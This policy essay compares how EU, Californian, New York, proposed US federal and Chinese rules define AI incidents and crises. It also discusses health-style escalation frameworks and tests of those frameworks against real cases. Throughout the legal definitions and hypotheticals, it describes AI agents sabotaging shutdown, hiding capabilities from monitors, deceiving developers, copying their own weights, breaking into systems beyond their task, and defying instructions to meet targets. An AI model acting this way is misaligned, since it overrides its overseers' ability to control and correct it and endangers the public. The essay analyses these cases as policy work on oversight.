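The EU AI Act lets companies report a serious incident before they are sure an AI system caused it. Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk AI system must report once it has established a causal link or "the reasonable likelihood" of one, and in any case within 15 days of learning about the incident. If someone has died, the provider must report as soon as it suspects a causal link, and within 10 days at the latest. It can send an incomplete report first and finish it later. These duties won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank.

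The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI follows a similar sequence. It calls for a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, then updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days after the incident is resolved, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The reports have to cover the chain of events, the model's involvement and the root cause. Reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal, which should make companies a little less reluctant to report while they are still unsure.

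The Kill Switch bill requires more certainty. The Secretary of Homeland Security may order a company to act only after determining that a covered incident "has occurred". That seems a reasonable condition for forcing a company to shut down a model that millions of people use, especially since an appeal would not suspend the order. It would be a poor condition for declaring a crisis, because the government may need to declare one to get the people and information it needs to determine whether an incident has occurred.

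So officials may declare a crisis before they know what caused it, but they should have some evidence of AI involvement before they treat it as an *AI* crisis. A credible suspicion is enough to bring in AI specialists and ask developers to search their records. Before ordering a particular model shut down, officials need good evidence that it is involved and that stopping it would help. They should have even stronger evidence before making a public accusation, because an accusation is harder to reverse than a shutdown.

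Truby did not specify what makes a suspicion credible. Officials could ask for a specific reason, such as logs of an agent's activity or a developer's report that one of its systems is missing. The event must also be serious enough to count as a crisis in its own right.

Waiting for proof could cause harmful delays. If a government had asked the largest developers to check their records when Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, OpenAI might have found its agents four days earlier than it did.

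## How much harm, or danger of harm, is enough

Officials who have good evidence that an AI system played a part in an event must still decide whether the event is serious enough to treat as a crisis. Lawmakers have faced a similar question in deciding which incidents developers must report. Some of their thresholds require a billion dollars of damage, some require a single death, and a few require no harm at all.

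Most of these thresholds determine when a company must file a report. The Future Society points out that California, New York and the EU now require AI incident reporting. But it adds that "reporting is not response" and that the United States has no federal plan for a system that crosses a dangerous capability threshold. A crisis threshold might reasonably be higher than a reporting threshold, but these laws contain the most precise statements so far of how much harm from AI should worry a government.

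### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain publicly how they manage "catastrophic risks," meaning things that might happen. The term is easy to confuse with "critical safety incident," which is something that has already happened and that the developer must report to the state.

According to AGORA's copy of the law, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or destroys or damages more than $1 billion of property. In that incident, the model must also be giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out either a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion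 or theft if a person did it.

A critical safety incident is any of the following:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour don't count.

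The thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion therefore apply directly only to the second kind. If a developer loses control of a model and one person breaks an arm, the event is a critical safety incident. But if a man makes a nerve agent with expert help from a model and releases it, killing 40 people, nobody has lost control of the model. The event would have to qualify under the second kind, and the death toll is below 50. A lawyer could argue that the risk materialised even though fewer people died than might have, but the law doesn't clearly support that reading.

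The law also requires faster reporting when danger is imminent, but three of the four kinds of incident it covers require that harm has already occurred. A developer has 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, but only 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If a developer discovers that its model gave a customer working instructions for a nerve agent, but the customer hasn't used them yet, the 24-hour rule probably doesn't apply.

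New York now has almost the same thresholds, because the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's definitions of both terms nearly word for word. On 27 March 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments that brought the act closer to California's law, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)*, and enforcement begins on 1 January 2027. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that it has, which is less time than California allows.

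Under the New York law, a fall in the value of shares is also not damage to property. Suppose AI agents break into a listed company and do $20 million of damage, and its market value falls by $3 billion as a result. In New York the damage is $20 million. California's law has no such rule and defines property to include intangible property, so someone could argue there that the loss was more than $3 billion.

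### One death in Europe

The EU's threshold is much lower. Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm:

- a death, or serious damage to someone's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure that is both serious and irreversible
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights
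- serious harm to property or the environment.

The Act's definition of a serious incident closely resembles the OECD's definition of a serious AI incident, except that the Act does not require the breach of rights to be serious. On the Act's wording alone, a recruitment system that unlawfully rejects one applicant might cause a serious incident.

The event that leads to harm can be ordinary. Hunton, a law firm, reports that the Commission's draft guidance of September 2025 lists misclassifications, large drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour as examples of an incident or malfunction. An hour of downtime in a diagnostic system is a serious incident under the Act if a patient dies because of the delay, but not if nobody is harmed.

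Companies have complained that they can't tell how much harm counts as "serious". According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the Act leaves many terms in the definition vague or undefined, and the draft guidance is partly meant to clarify them. Another firm, Latham & Watkins, expected the final guidance to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has since postponed the reporting duties that the guidance explains.

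Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", according to act legal. The Commission has published a template for these reports, and the code of practice for such models adds deadlines based on severity. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), which compares the code with Chinese and American rules, reports a deadline of two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

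The five-day deadline covers more than the Act's definition does, because a serious cybersecurity breach may not kill anyone or disrupt infrastructure. The code is voluntary, but providers that don't sign it must show that they comply with the Act in another way.

Lawyers and trainers already disagree about how this applies to real events. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, September 2026) questions whether the Act required a report that OpenAI sent under it. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the break-in at Hugging Face was reportable, but warns that future incidents may not be. Such a break-in doesn't fit the Act's four harms well. Hugging Face had to repair its systems, but it is unclear when the cost of repairs becomes "serious harm to property".

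### The Kill Switch bill

The AI Kill Switch Act has a lower casualty threshold than California's law and also has triggers that don't depend on casualties. The bill has not become law, and on 26 November 2026 it was still with the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Its sponsor, Democratic congressman Ted Lieu, wanted the House to pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January, after which it would have to be reintroduced. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) listed a kill switch among the proposals before Congress on 4 December but found no clear consensus on which would become law.

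The text from the US House of Representatives gives four kinds of "covered incident":

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
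- a loss-of-control scenario.

Only the second has a minimum, and unlike California's, it ignores injuries. If an agent's unintended conduct kills 8 people and seriously injures 45, the total of 53 exceeds California's figure of 50, but the 8 deaths are below the bill's figure of 10. In some cases, the bill may count financial losses that California's wording does not. If agents close a port for a week and traders lose $1.5 billion of business without any cargo being damaged or lost, the bill's "economic damages" would probably cover the loss, but California's "damage to, or loss of, property" might not.

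The other three kinds require no harm. Any goal that the developer or operator did not intend is enough for a loss-of-control scenario. For example, an AI agent meant to book the cheapest train ticket might learn to prefer tickets that customers rate highly, and somebody pays £4 too much as a result. On a literal reading, this is a covered incident that the company must report within 15 days.

If a company's agents carry out 10 million tasks a day and pursue an unintended goal in one of every 100,000, the company will have 100 covered incidents a day, or 36,500 a year. Officials reading that many reports would probably miss an important one.

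The phrase "developer or operator" may also make ordinary misuse count as loss of control. The bill seems to distinguish operators from users, since it requires companies to notify "each operator or user" of an emergency order. If a customer who counts only as a user tells an agent to break into a bank, the agent is pursuing a goal that neither the developer nor the operator intended. That would make it a loss-of-control scenario even though the agent is obeying the customer.

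The lack of a minimum level of harm is defensible for sabotage and concealment. An agent that blocks its own shutdown command may do no harm today, because an engineer can pull out a cable. But a more capable agent might do the same in a hospital, and officials would want to know about the first case before 10 people died in the second. The bill also requires any emergency order to be proportionate, so the government couldn't properly shut down a large model over a trivial incident.

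But the bill's single definition has to work for both reports and emergency powers. California's fourth kind of incident is a better model. It covers deception without requiring harm, but only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The same condition in the federal bill would exclude the train ticket case but still cover the agent that blocks its shutdown, if its reason for doing so could lead to something much worse.

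The bill may also exclude the event that its sponsors used to promote it. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) cites the Hugging Face break-in and claims that the bill addresses the problems the break-in caused. But the break-in began in an evaluation, so the bill's exclusion for structured testing could leave it out.

Broadband Breakfast identifies another obstacle. The bill covers systems that a company offers to others, and the break-in reportedly involved a model that OpenAI had not released. Lieu's office identifies the model as GPT-5.6 Sol. A third comes from Adam Thierer, an opponent of the bill at the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation. He told Reason (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026) that the system "was directed to do something, and then did it". If he is right, OpenAI could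 argue that the agents pursued an intended goal by unintended means. That argument is weaker than the other two, because the bill lists behaviour contrary to instructions as an example of a loss-of-control scenario.

The mismatch has a fairly innocent explanation. Virtualization Review (2026) points out that the posted draft is dated before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. The drafters therefore could not have tested their wording against it, though the sponsors had a week to do so before they announced the bill.

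Their second example also doesn't fit the bill's emergency power, which requires a covered incident to have occurred. Lieu's office says that two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, had such advanced hacking abilities that the Department of Commerce had to use an export law to shut them down. The department was responding to what the models could do, and having a dangerous ability is not a covered incident.

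### China's plan and its four levels

China has included AI in its general emergency planning but hasn't published a threshold of deaths or damage at which an AI event becomes an emergency. According to Zhang and colleagues, the National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 listed "artificial intelligence security" among the areas that require "mass monitoring and prevention", alongside earthquakes, infectious diseases and the security of network data.

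Zhang and colleagues infer from the list that the Chinese authorities are seriously considering catastrophic risks from AI. The list is fairly weak evidence for that, since it includes data security failures, many of which are small. They define an AI catastrophe as an event on the scale of a major natural disaster, with at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars of damage. They note that this is consistent with the most severe level in China's plan for natural disaster relief and with California's definition of catastrophic risk, but the emergency plan doesn't apply this benchmark to AI.

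TC260, the Chinese committee that sets technical standards for cybersecurity, issued a more detailed scheme in September 2025. Its guide to emergency response for generative AI services has ten categories of incident and four levels of severity. The incidents include tampering with models and using AI to carry out cyberattacks.

TC260 took the ten categories from a national standard for cybersecurity incidents, GB/T 20986-2023. That standard also sorts incidents into four levels, from "general" to "especially major", based on the importance of what they affect, the loss to the business or service, and the harm to society. If the guide's levels follow the standard as its categories do, they measure consequences for systems, services and the public, not how capable the AI model is or how far its behaviour departed from its instructions.

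This makes the levels useful when a chatbot fails or publishes something illegal. They would be less useful to an official who learns that a chatbot has given someone a recipe for a pathogen, because every system is still running and society hasn't yet suffered harm. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap, saying that Chinese rules mainly deal with harmful content and security problems and do much less to prevent catastrophes.

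### Public safety and national security are separate conditions

The Strategist's definition of an AI crisis requires a threat to "public safety or national security". A threat to either one meets this requirement, and an event can threaten one without the other.

Public safety concerns people's lives and health and the services that protect them. An AI agent that accidentally ruins a town's water treatment threatens public safety without affecting the country's defences. National security concerns the state's ability to defend itself, keep its secrets and act independently. A foreign intelligence service that copies a model capable of breaking into military networks threatens national security, even though nobody may be in immediate physical danger. A terrorist group that makes a nerve agent with a model's help threatens both.

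American cyber policy recognizes the second kind of threat without waiting for casualties. Presidential Policy Directive 41, which President Obama issued in 2016, defines a significant cyber incident as one "likely to result in demonstrable harm" to national security, foreign relations, the economy, public confidence, civil liberties, or public health and safety. Congress put almost the same definition into the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022.

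US agencies also rate the severity of cyber incidents on a scale from 0 to 5. An incident counts as significant from level 3, when it is likely to have a demonstrable effect on one of those interests. At level 4, the likely effect must itself be significant. Level 5 is for an imminent threat to large-scale infrastructure services, the stability of the government or people's lives. The scale is executive guidance, which a president can replace more easily than a statute.

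Espionage can therefore qualify without hurting anyone. In December 2020, the US government learned that intruders had hidden malicious code in an update to SolarWinds software and used it to spy on federal agencies. Nobody had died, but the intruders' access to government secrets was harmful enough for the FBI and two other agencies to set up the coordination group that the 2016 directive provides for. The agencies later described the operation as an effort to gather intelligence.

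A theft of model weights could qualify in the same way if it was likely to harm national security. That would depend on the model and the thief. Such harm would be likely if a hostile state copied one of the most capable hacking models, but a student who copied a mediocre model would mainly harm its owner.

"National security" is a broad enough term that a minister could apply it to a foreign competitor that has copied a profitable but harmless model, or to an embarrassing leak. Outsiders might not be able to check the claim, because the evidence would be secret. A claim about public safety is easier to test, since people can usually ask whose life or health is in danger. The two conditions should stay separate, and a government that relies on national security should have to explain what the country would lose, at least to a court or a committee that can see secret evidence.

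Sponsors of legislation sometimes use "public safety" and "national security" more loosely than the text of their bills does. *OpenAI Cyber Incident Fuels Capitol Hill Action* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), an article on Lieu's website, describes the Kill Switch bill as giving the government power over models that pose an unacceptable risk "to public safety or national security". The bill's definition of a covered incident contains neither phrase. It would let the government act over an incident involving a train ticket that threatens neither, but not over a foreign state's theft of model weights that clearly threatens national security.

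### Harm done and harm threatened

Suppose officials get two reports on the same morning. In the first, an AI agent has caused an explosion at a chemical plant, killing 12 people. Firefighters have put out the fire, and the operator has switched off the agent, which runs no other plant. In the second, someone has stolen a copy of the weights of a model that is very good at finding weaknesses in hospital software, and there is no sign that anyone has used the copy.

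The government can't save the 12 people who died in the explosion, but it may still be able to prevent deaths from the theft. Suppose analysts think there is a 5% chance that the thieves will use the model in an attack that kills 400 people. The expected number of deaths is 0.05 × 400 = 20. If hospitals can reduce the chance to 2% by repairing their software this week, the expected number falls to 8, so acting on the theft would save 12 lives on average. Officials who count only harm that has already happened would still rank the explosion as the more serious event.

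The best argument for counting danger is that officials can only affect what happens next. Apart from the care that victims need, past harm should therefore concern them mainly as evidence about future harm. For example, an explosion at a plant run by an AI agent would matter much more if the same agent were running thirty other plants.

The argument is especially strong for stolen weights because nobody can be sure of getting them back. Before the theft, the developer could monitor the model's users and block the dangerous ones. The thieves can remove the model's safeguards, run it in private and pass it on. The police might find the only copy if they act in the first few days, but they have much less chance of recovering every copy once there are fifty.

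When a model has given somebody real help with a weapon, there may still be time to prevent an attack. A man who has just learned how to correct his recipe for a nerve agent still has to buy ingredients, find somewhere to work and make the substance without poisoning himself. The police could stop him at any of these steps, but they may miss every opportunity if the developer's duty to report begins only when somebody is hurt.

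The objection to counting danger is that it has no natural limit. Every capable model could help someone do something terrible, so a government that counts any danger will always be in a crisis. Measuring danger by expected deaths doesn't solve this. A one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people comes to 8,000 expected deaths, far more than in most disasters, and nobody can tell whether the chance is one in a million or one in a billion. An official could therefore use a speculative scenario to justify emergency powers at any time.

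An emergency plan has to help officials recognize when they need to act differently from the day before. If the general danger from AI were enough to activate the plan, it would always be active and couldn't serve that purpose. Some politicians think the general danger is enough. AP reports that Senator Bernie Sanders said in December 2026 that AI development should be considered a national emergency. He could be right about how dangerous it is, and Congress can debate his remedy, a permanent ban on superintelligence.

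A definition can limit which dangers count by requiring them to be imminent. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that another bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the commerce secretary halt or limit AI work at a company whose conduct poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". That wording excludes remote dangers and small ones. But it might also exclude the theft of a model's weights, because the thieves may need months to prepare an attack.

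A better test is whether the chance to prevent the harm is about to disappear. The attack may be months away, but the police need to search for the copy now. A definition could count a danger when a specific event has created or sharply increased it, there is a credible route from that event to grave harm, and delay would leave the government with much worse options. The general risk from AI development would not count because it involves no specific event. The train ticket would not count either because, on the facts so far, it has no credible route to grave harm. The theft of a powerful hacking model and the help with the nerve agent would both meet all three conditions.

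People can still disagree about what is "credible" or "grave", and officials will make mistakes. Officials should probably accept a lower probability as enough when the possible harm is greater. A 5% chance of 400 deaths may justify repairing hospital software over a weekend, but the same chance of one broken server doesn't justify calling staff in at night. The American cyber definition is too strict if "likely" means more likely than not, because it would exclude a one-in-three chance of a nerve agent attack.

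### Three cases under every text

The differences between the texts are easier to see when each is applied to the same three hypothetical cases. In the first, an AI agent at a chemical plant raises the pressure in a tank to meet a production target, against its instructions. The tank explodes, killing 12 people, seriously injuring nobody else and doing $40 million of damage. In the second, human thieves steal the weights of a powerful hacking model, with no known harm. In the third, a company's AI agents are doing market research for a customer and, without being asked to, break into another firm's systems to get its data. That firm spends $5 million on repairs. All the models are large and recent enough for the laws to cover them, and none of the events happens during a test.

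| Text | Explosion: 12 deaths, $40 million | Stolen weights, no known harm | Break-in: $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE Act: harm level for catastrophic risk | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act: critical safety incident | Yes, if this is a loss of control | No | No, unless the agents deceived their developer in a way that shows greater catastrophic risk |
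| EU AI Act: serious incident | Yes, one death is enough | Probably not | Doubtful |
| EU code of practice: reportable | Yes | Yes, if the breach is serious | Possibly, as a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Kill Switch bill: covered incident | Yes, at least 10 deaths | No | Yes, an unintended goal is enough |
| US significant cyber incident | Possibly | Yes, if harm to national security is likely | Probably not |
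| TC260 guide: severity level | Probably high | Depends on the importance of the model | Probably low |

The American state laws don't define "loss of control", so it isn't completely certain that they cover even the explosion. A court might use the narrow meaning, in which regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. The explosion would then not count as loss of control, because the operator switched off the agent at the plant. The 12 deaths would have to count as harm from a catastrophic risk, but they are well below the threshold of 50. California law might therefore not require anyone to report the explosion, though every other text in the table at least might cover it.

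Whether the Kill Switch bill covers the theft of the weights depends on who took them. The bill gives a system's unauthorised access to its *own* weights as an example of a loss-of-control scenario, so if an agent copied the weights for itself, that would be a covered incident with no minimum harm required. If human spies stole the same file, the bill would not cover it until the system did something on the bill's list.

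The texts' ranking of the cases may also differ from an emergency planner's. Under Australia's test, a crisis needs an immediate national response outside ordinary arrangements. The explosion probably doesn't need one, since local emergency services and a safety regulator can deal with it once the agent is off. The break-in probably doesn't either, since the firm can repair its own systems, unless the agents are still loose or have moved on to other companies. The theft is the most likely of the three to need ministers that day, but it is the only one the developer wouldn't have to report under either the American state laws or the Kill Switch bill.

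## Deciding that an incident has become a crisis

A threshold is only useful if officials can tell, from the facts they have that day, whether an event has reached it. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises in which the research organisation RAND Europe watched senior officials try to make that judgement. The exercises took place in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 officials playing members of a cabinet.

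The players learned that criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model, for large-scale cyberattacks. Their government had funded and publicly backed the model's developer. In the second round, a rival open-weight model appeared with the same abilities and few safeguards, so the players could no longer limit the danger by pressuring one company.

The players had trouble deciding when a rising number of attacks had gone from an operational problem to a national crisis. They had no agreed triggers, and they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. No agency had assessed how exposed the country's infrastructure was, so the players couldn't tell which attacks to deal with first. They depended on the developer for facts about the model. Acting against the developer would have meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong product, which gives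 a cabinet a reason to keep calling the attacks routine.

The exercises are good evidence that players have this argument, but weaker evidence that a threshold would end it. Shamir and colleagues report no session in which the players started with agreed triggers. Under a rule such as "thirty hospitals in a week", players might just have argued about whether the thirtieth hospital counted. Still, *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that players in an earlier set of RAND exercises wanted something similar. Facing a simulated robot insurgency, they wanted a detailed response plan before the crisis, and people who could analyse AI systems and cyberattacks quickly.

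Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold for an emergency response to loss of control. They point out that developers' safety frameworks don share a common approach to escalation, and that experts disagree about which warning signs matter. Most detection relies on tests before release and on the developer's own monitoring, and a model may behave differently in a test than after release. Even with a perfect threshold, officials could therefore lack a reliable measurement to compare with it.

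Developers also have a commercial reason to leave their triggers vague. Mengesha argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2026) that a written trigger reduces a company's freedom to bargain with regulators and respond to competitors. Mengesha wants developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies to file plans with a public authority, stating what would make them act and what they would do. Such filings might reveal that a hospital expects the developer to switch off a faulty model at once, while the developer expects to wait for a government order.

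### How health officials split the decision

Public health officials have a similar problem with outbreaks, and they solved part of it by making two decisions instead of one. Under the International Health Regulations, 196 countries have agreed on when to tell the World Health Organisation (WHO) about a disease. A country must report even a single case of smallpox, SARS, polio from the wild virus, or human influenza of a new subtype. For other worrying events, its officials have 48 hours to consider four questions:

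- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of these questions is yes, the country must notify the WHO within 24 hours. The WHO's Director-General decides separately whether the event is an international emergency, after hearing from a committee of experts, and most reported events never become one. A health ministry can therefore report early without claiming that a disaster is under way.

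Early notification doesn't guarantee an early declaration. The WHO heard about the West African Ebola outbreak in March 2014 but declared an international emergency only in August, when more than 900 people had died.

The four questions would need little rewriting for AI. "Spread" could include the same model failing in another country, and the last question could be whether other governments might block the model. The list of diseases is harder to adapt. A laboratory can establish whether a patient has smallpox, but Mengesha points out that AI harms often lack such clear boundaries. For example, a model might copy itself out of a company's network and then fail to improve itself, leaving officials unsure how dangerous the copy is.

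### Eight steps for an AI incident

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, have tried to build an equivalent for AI. Their framework is for deciding whether an incident needs an international response. It has three possible results. "Escalate" means that countries need to coordinate, "alert" means that they should share information or offer help, and "discard" means that no international response is necessary, although national authorities may still have plenty to do. An assessor goes through eight steps in order:

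1. Was an AI system a cause? The assessor also records how confident the answer is, and keeps an unclear case open while somebody investigates.
2. Is the system in scope? Some laws exclude military systems, for example.
3. Has a system given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon? Has somebody taken the weights of a dangerous model, without confirmation that the copy is contained? Does the developer lack a confirmed ability to correct the system or shut it down? One yes is enough to escalate immediately, before anyone knows of any harm.
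4. Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? If so, the assessor adds their harms together.
5. Has harm of a recognised kind occurred, and has it reached level 4 (severe) or level 5 (catastrophic) on a five-level scale?
6. Do countries need to act together because the harm is crossing borders?
7. Will permanent harm in one country have consequences in others?
8. Was there a near miss that would have reached level 4 or 5, and could the same failure affect other developers' systems or other countries? If so, the result is an alert.

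The third step replaces the WHO's list of diseases, and it works well for stolen weights and weapons advice. The question about shutdown is a problem for open-weight models, because no developer can recall them. Taken literally, it would mean that any incident caused by such a model escalates at once, even a chatbot's bad tax advice. It would be better to ask whether anyone can stop the particular system doing the harm.

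For the seventh step, Gomez and colleagues divide recovery into four stages. Responders stop the harmful process, regain control of the system, restore its technical state, and then repair the damage to society. A company whose model has learned from poisoned data might block the source in an afternoon but need months to retrain the model. While the facts are uncertain, assessors should use the worst estimate that fits the evidence and lower it later. Gomez and colleagues take this reasoning from environmental economics, where Arrow and Fisher showed in 1974 that uncertainty makes it valuable to avoid irreversible steps. A government that treats a permanent harm as minor may lose options for good.

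The framework's longer first version treats level 4 harm as enough to escalate, while the shorter version, a workshop paper, also requires the harm to be spreading across borders. The chemical plant explosion that killed 12 people would presumably reach level 4, so under the longer version it would warrant an international response even if the operator had already switched off the agent and the country needed no help. The shorter version's rule makes more sense for an international framework, but a national government would want to know about the explosion either way.

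### What happened to ten real incidents

Gomez and colleagues tested the framework by taking ten real incidents through the steps. Five escalated, two led to alerts, and they discarded three.

| Incident | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-linked espionage campaign using Claude | Escalate | Severe harm to critical infrastructure in several countries |
| Sexualised fake images of real people, made with xAI's Grok | Escalate | Many small harms with a shared cause, spreading across at least 12 jurisdictions |
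| Exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert | Researchers found it before any known misuse, but other platforms could have the same weakness |
| Psychological harm from conversations with chatbots | Escalate | Harm across several providers, with reported deaths |
| AI agent that published an attack on a programmer who had rejected its code | Alert | Only one person was harmed, but many agents could do the same |
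| Alleged ricin plot in India | Discard | No confirmed use of AI |
| Israeli military targeting systems | Discard | Military systems were out of scope |
| School shooting in British Columbia, after OpenAI had flagged the attacker's chats | Discard | AI might have helped to detect the danger but did not cause the attack |
| Influence campaign funded by Russian military intelligence | Escalate | Severe combined harm in several countries |
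| Russian-linked websites that fed disinformation into AI training data | Escalate | Severe harm that is hard to remove from models |

The discarded cases are the most informative. The ricin case was grave because chemicals were seized and there were signs that the plotters had scouted targets. But the accused was a doctor who already knew some toxicology, and there was no public evidence that he had used AI. Discarding the case seems to conflict with the first step, under which an unclear case stays open. Gomez and colleagues ask whether they need a "hold for investigation" result. A crisis plan certainly needs one, because the police or the developer may have the records that would settle whether AI was involved. If those records showed that a model had given expert help with ricin, the case would escalate immediately.

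The military case was probably the most severe of the ten. It involved allegations that strikes barely reviewed by people had caused mass civilian casualties. Israel's military disputes that account. The framework proposes no exclusions of its own, but Gomez and colleagues applied the military exclusions in existing law and discarded the case. They suggest that such cases should at least go to another body.

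In the Canadian case, OpenAI had closed the attacker's account but had not told the police, because the conversations did not meet its internal threshold for a credible and imminent risk. This was also a decision about escalation, which the company made alone before any government was involved, and the framework does not clearly cover such decisions.

The two versions also disagree about why some incidents escalated. The workshop paper attributes the espionage campaign's result to immediate escalation. In the longer version's detailed record, there was no immediate trigger because Anthropic never lost control of its model, and the case escalated on severity. For the fake images and the psychological harm, the workshop paper attributes escalation to the severity step, while the longer version attributes it to the spread across borders and calls the severity step "essentially non-functional"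 for harms of this type. Both cases scored level 3 in several categories, and the framework has no way to add those scores together.

This is a useful first test, but it can't establish how well the framework works. Gomez and colleagues designed the steps, chose the incidents and judged the results. No independent panel decided beforehand which incidents deserved an international response, so nobody can say how many answers were right. The data-poisoning case is part of the Russian influence campaign, so there are fewer than ten separate tests. Nearly all the incidents were notable, so the test gives little idea of how often the framework would flag trivial ones. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is small and that other assessors might judge differently, and they recommend exercises with policymakers and developers.

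### Why rules miss incidents

Gomez and colleagues also compared their framework with the EU AI Act and California's SB 53, and found four features that make rules miss serious incidents. One is the requirement for confirmed harm, as in the thresholds for stolen weights. A developer may see that thieves have copied a model but never find out what they did with it.

Legal terms that nobody can check quickly also delay the decision. To apply the EU's test of a breach of fundamental-rights duties, an engineer on the night shift would have to know every relevant duty and recognise a breach in the company's data. By contrast, DORA, the EU's rules for banks and other financial firms, has thresholds that anyone with the right records can check in minutes, such as whether a computer failure affects over 100,000 clients, lasts more than 24 hours or reaches at least two member states.

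Rules also miss small harms that add up. At the peak, people used Grok to make about 6,700 sexualised images an hour without the subjects' consent. Gomez and colleagues suggest that one such image might score 2 or 3 out of 5 for severity, so an assessor who scored each image separately would never escalate. DORA addresses a similar problem by requiring firms to combine failures with the same root cause.

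The AI framework combines incidents that share a technical cause, such as the same model, if they occur within about 30 days of each other. The window is 60 days for incidents in a shared setting, such as companion chatbots, and 90 days for the same behaviour in different models. These windows would work well for the water companies in the first section, where each failure cuts off a few thousand homes, but the pumping agent is the same and the failures are hours apart. Because each water company sees only its own reports, someone has to see the reports from all of them to make the connection.

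The windows can be too short to capture a deliberate campaign. Investigators linked parts of the Russian operation months or years after they happened, when the windows had closed. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, add that some of these campaigns left no signal in any developer's systems and were discovered through intelligence work and journalism. But a group can also be too broad. If false answers from chatbots count as one behaviour, there will be new cases every day, the group will never close, and its combined harm will eventually reach level 4. A crisis rule should probably combine incidents only when responders could deal with them together, for example by correcting one model or stopping one group of people.

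The fourth cause is that most rules are written for events, but some harms have no starting date. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or more than 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The estimate doesn't establish that ChatGPT caused these signs, but if chatbots do cause some of the harm, it happens every week in many countries. The framework would always classify it as spreading across borders, so officials would have to escalate it permanently or learn to ignore it.

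Gomez and colleagues propose borrowing a method from banking. Banks always lose some money to fraud, so supervisors watch for losses that rise well above the usual level. AI developers would first have to agree on what to count, then measure it continuously and set a tolerance that triggers a report when the rate exceeds it.

Suppose a chatbot has 800 million weekly users and 0.07% of them, or 560,000 people, show signs of a mental health crisis. A rise to 0.09% would add 160,000 people. Chance alone would rarely move the total by more than a couple of thousand, so officials could be confident that something had changed. They would then have to find out whether the chatbot, its users or the company's counting method had changed.

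The baseline matters as much as the tolerance. If officials compare each year with the one before and allow a rise of 20%, the rate could grow by 15% every year without exceeding the tolerance, and double in five years. Comparing every year with the original baseline would prevent this. A company that chooses its own baseline can also make a bad situation look normal. The method is useful for deciding when a continuing harm has become urgent, but someone still has to decide how much of that harm is acceptable.

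### When a likely false alarm is worth acting on

Every trigger for declaring a crisis involves a tradeoff between false alarms and missed alarms. Mengesha warns that false alarms damage credibility and create pressure to relax the rules, while missed alarms let harm build up unseen.

Suppose a full national response costs $50 million if the alarm is false, and a missed crisis costs $5 billion. If *p* is the probability that an event is a crisis, the government should respond when *p* × $5 billion is greater than (1 − *p*) × $50 million, which is true when *p* is above 1/101, or about 1%.

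Now suppose that one AI incident in 1,000 is a crisis. A monitoring team flags 90% of the crises, but also 5% of the other incidents. Out of 100,000 incidents, 100 are crises and the team flags 90 of them. It also flags 5% of the remaining 99,900, which is 4,995. The probability that a flagged incident is a crisis is therefore

90 / (90 + 4,995) ≈ 1.8%.

About 2 in 100 flags are true, which is above the 1% threshold for acting, so the government should act on every flag even though most are false. Gomez and colleagues would escalate before harm occurs only when severe harm is highly probable without action. On these figures, that standard would be much too cautious about escalating.

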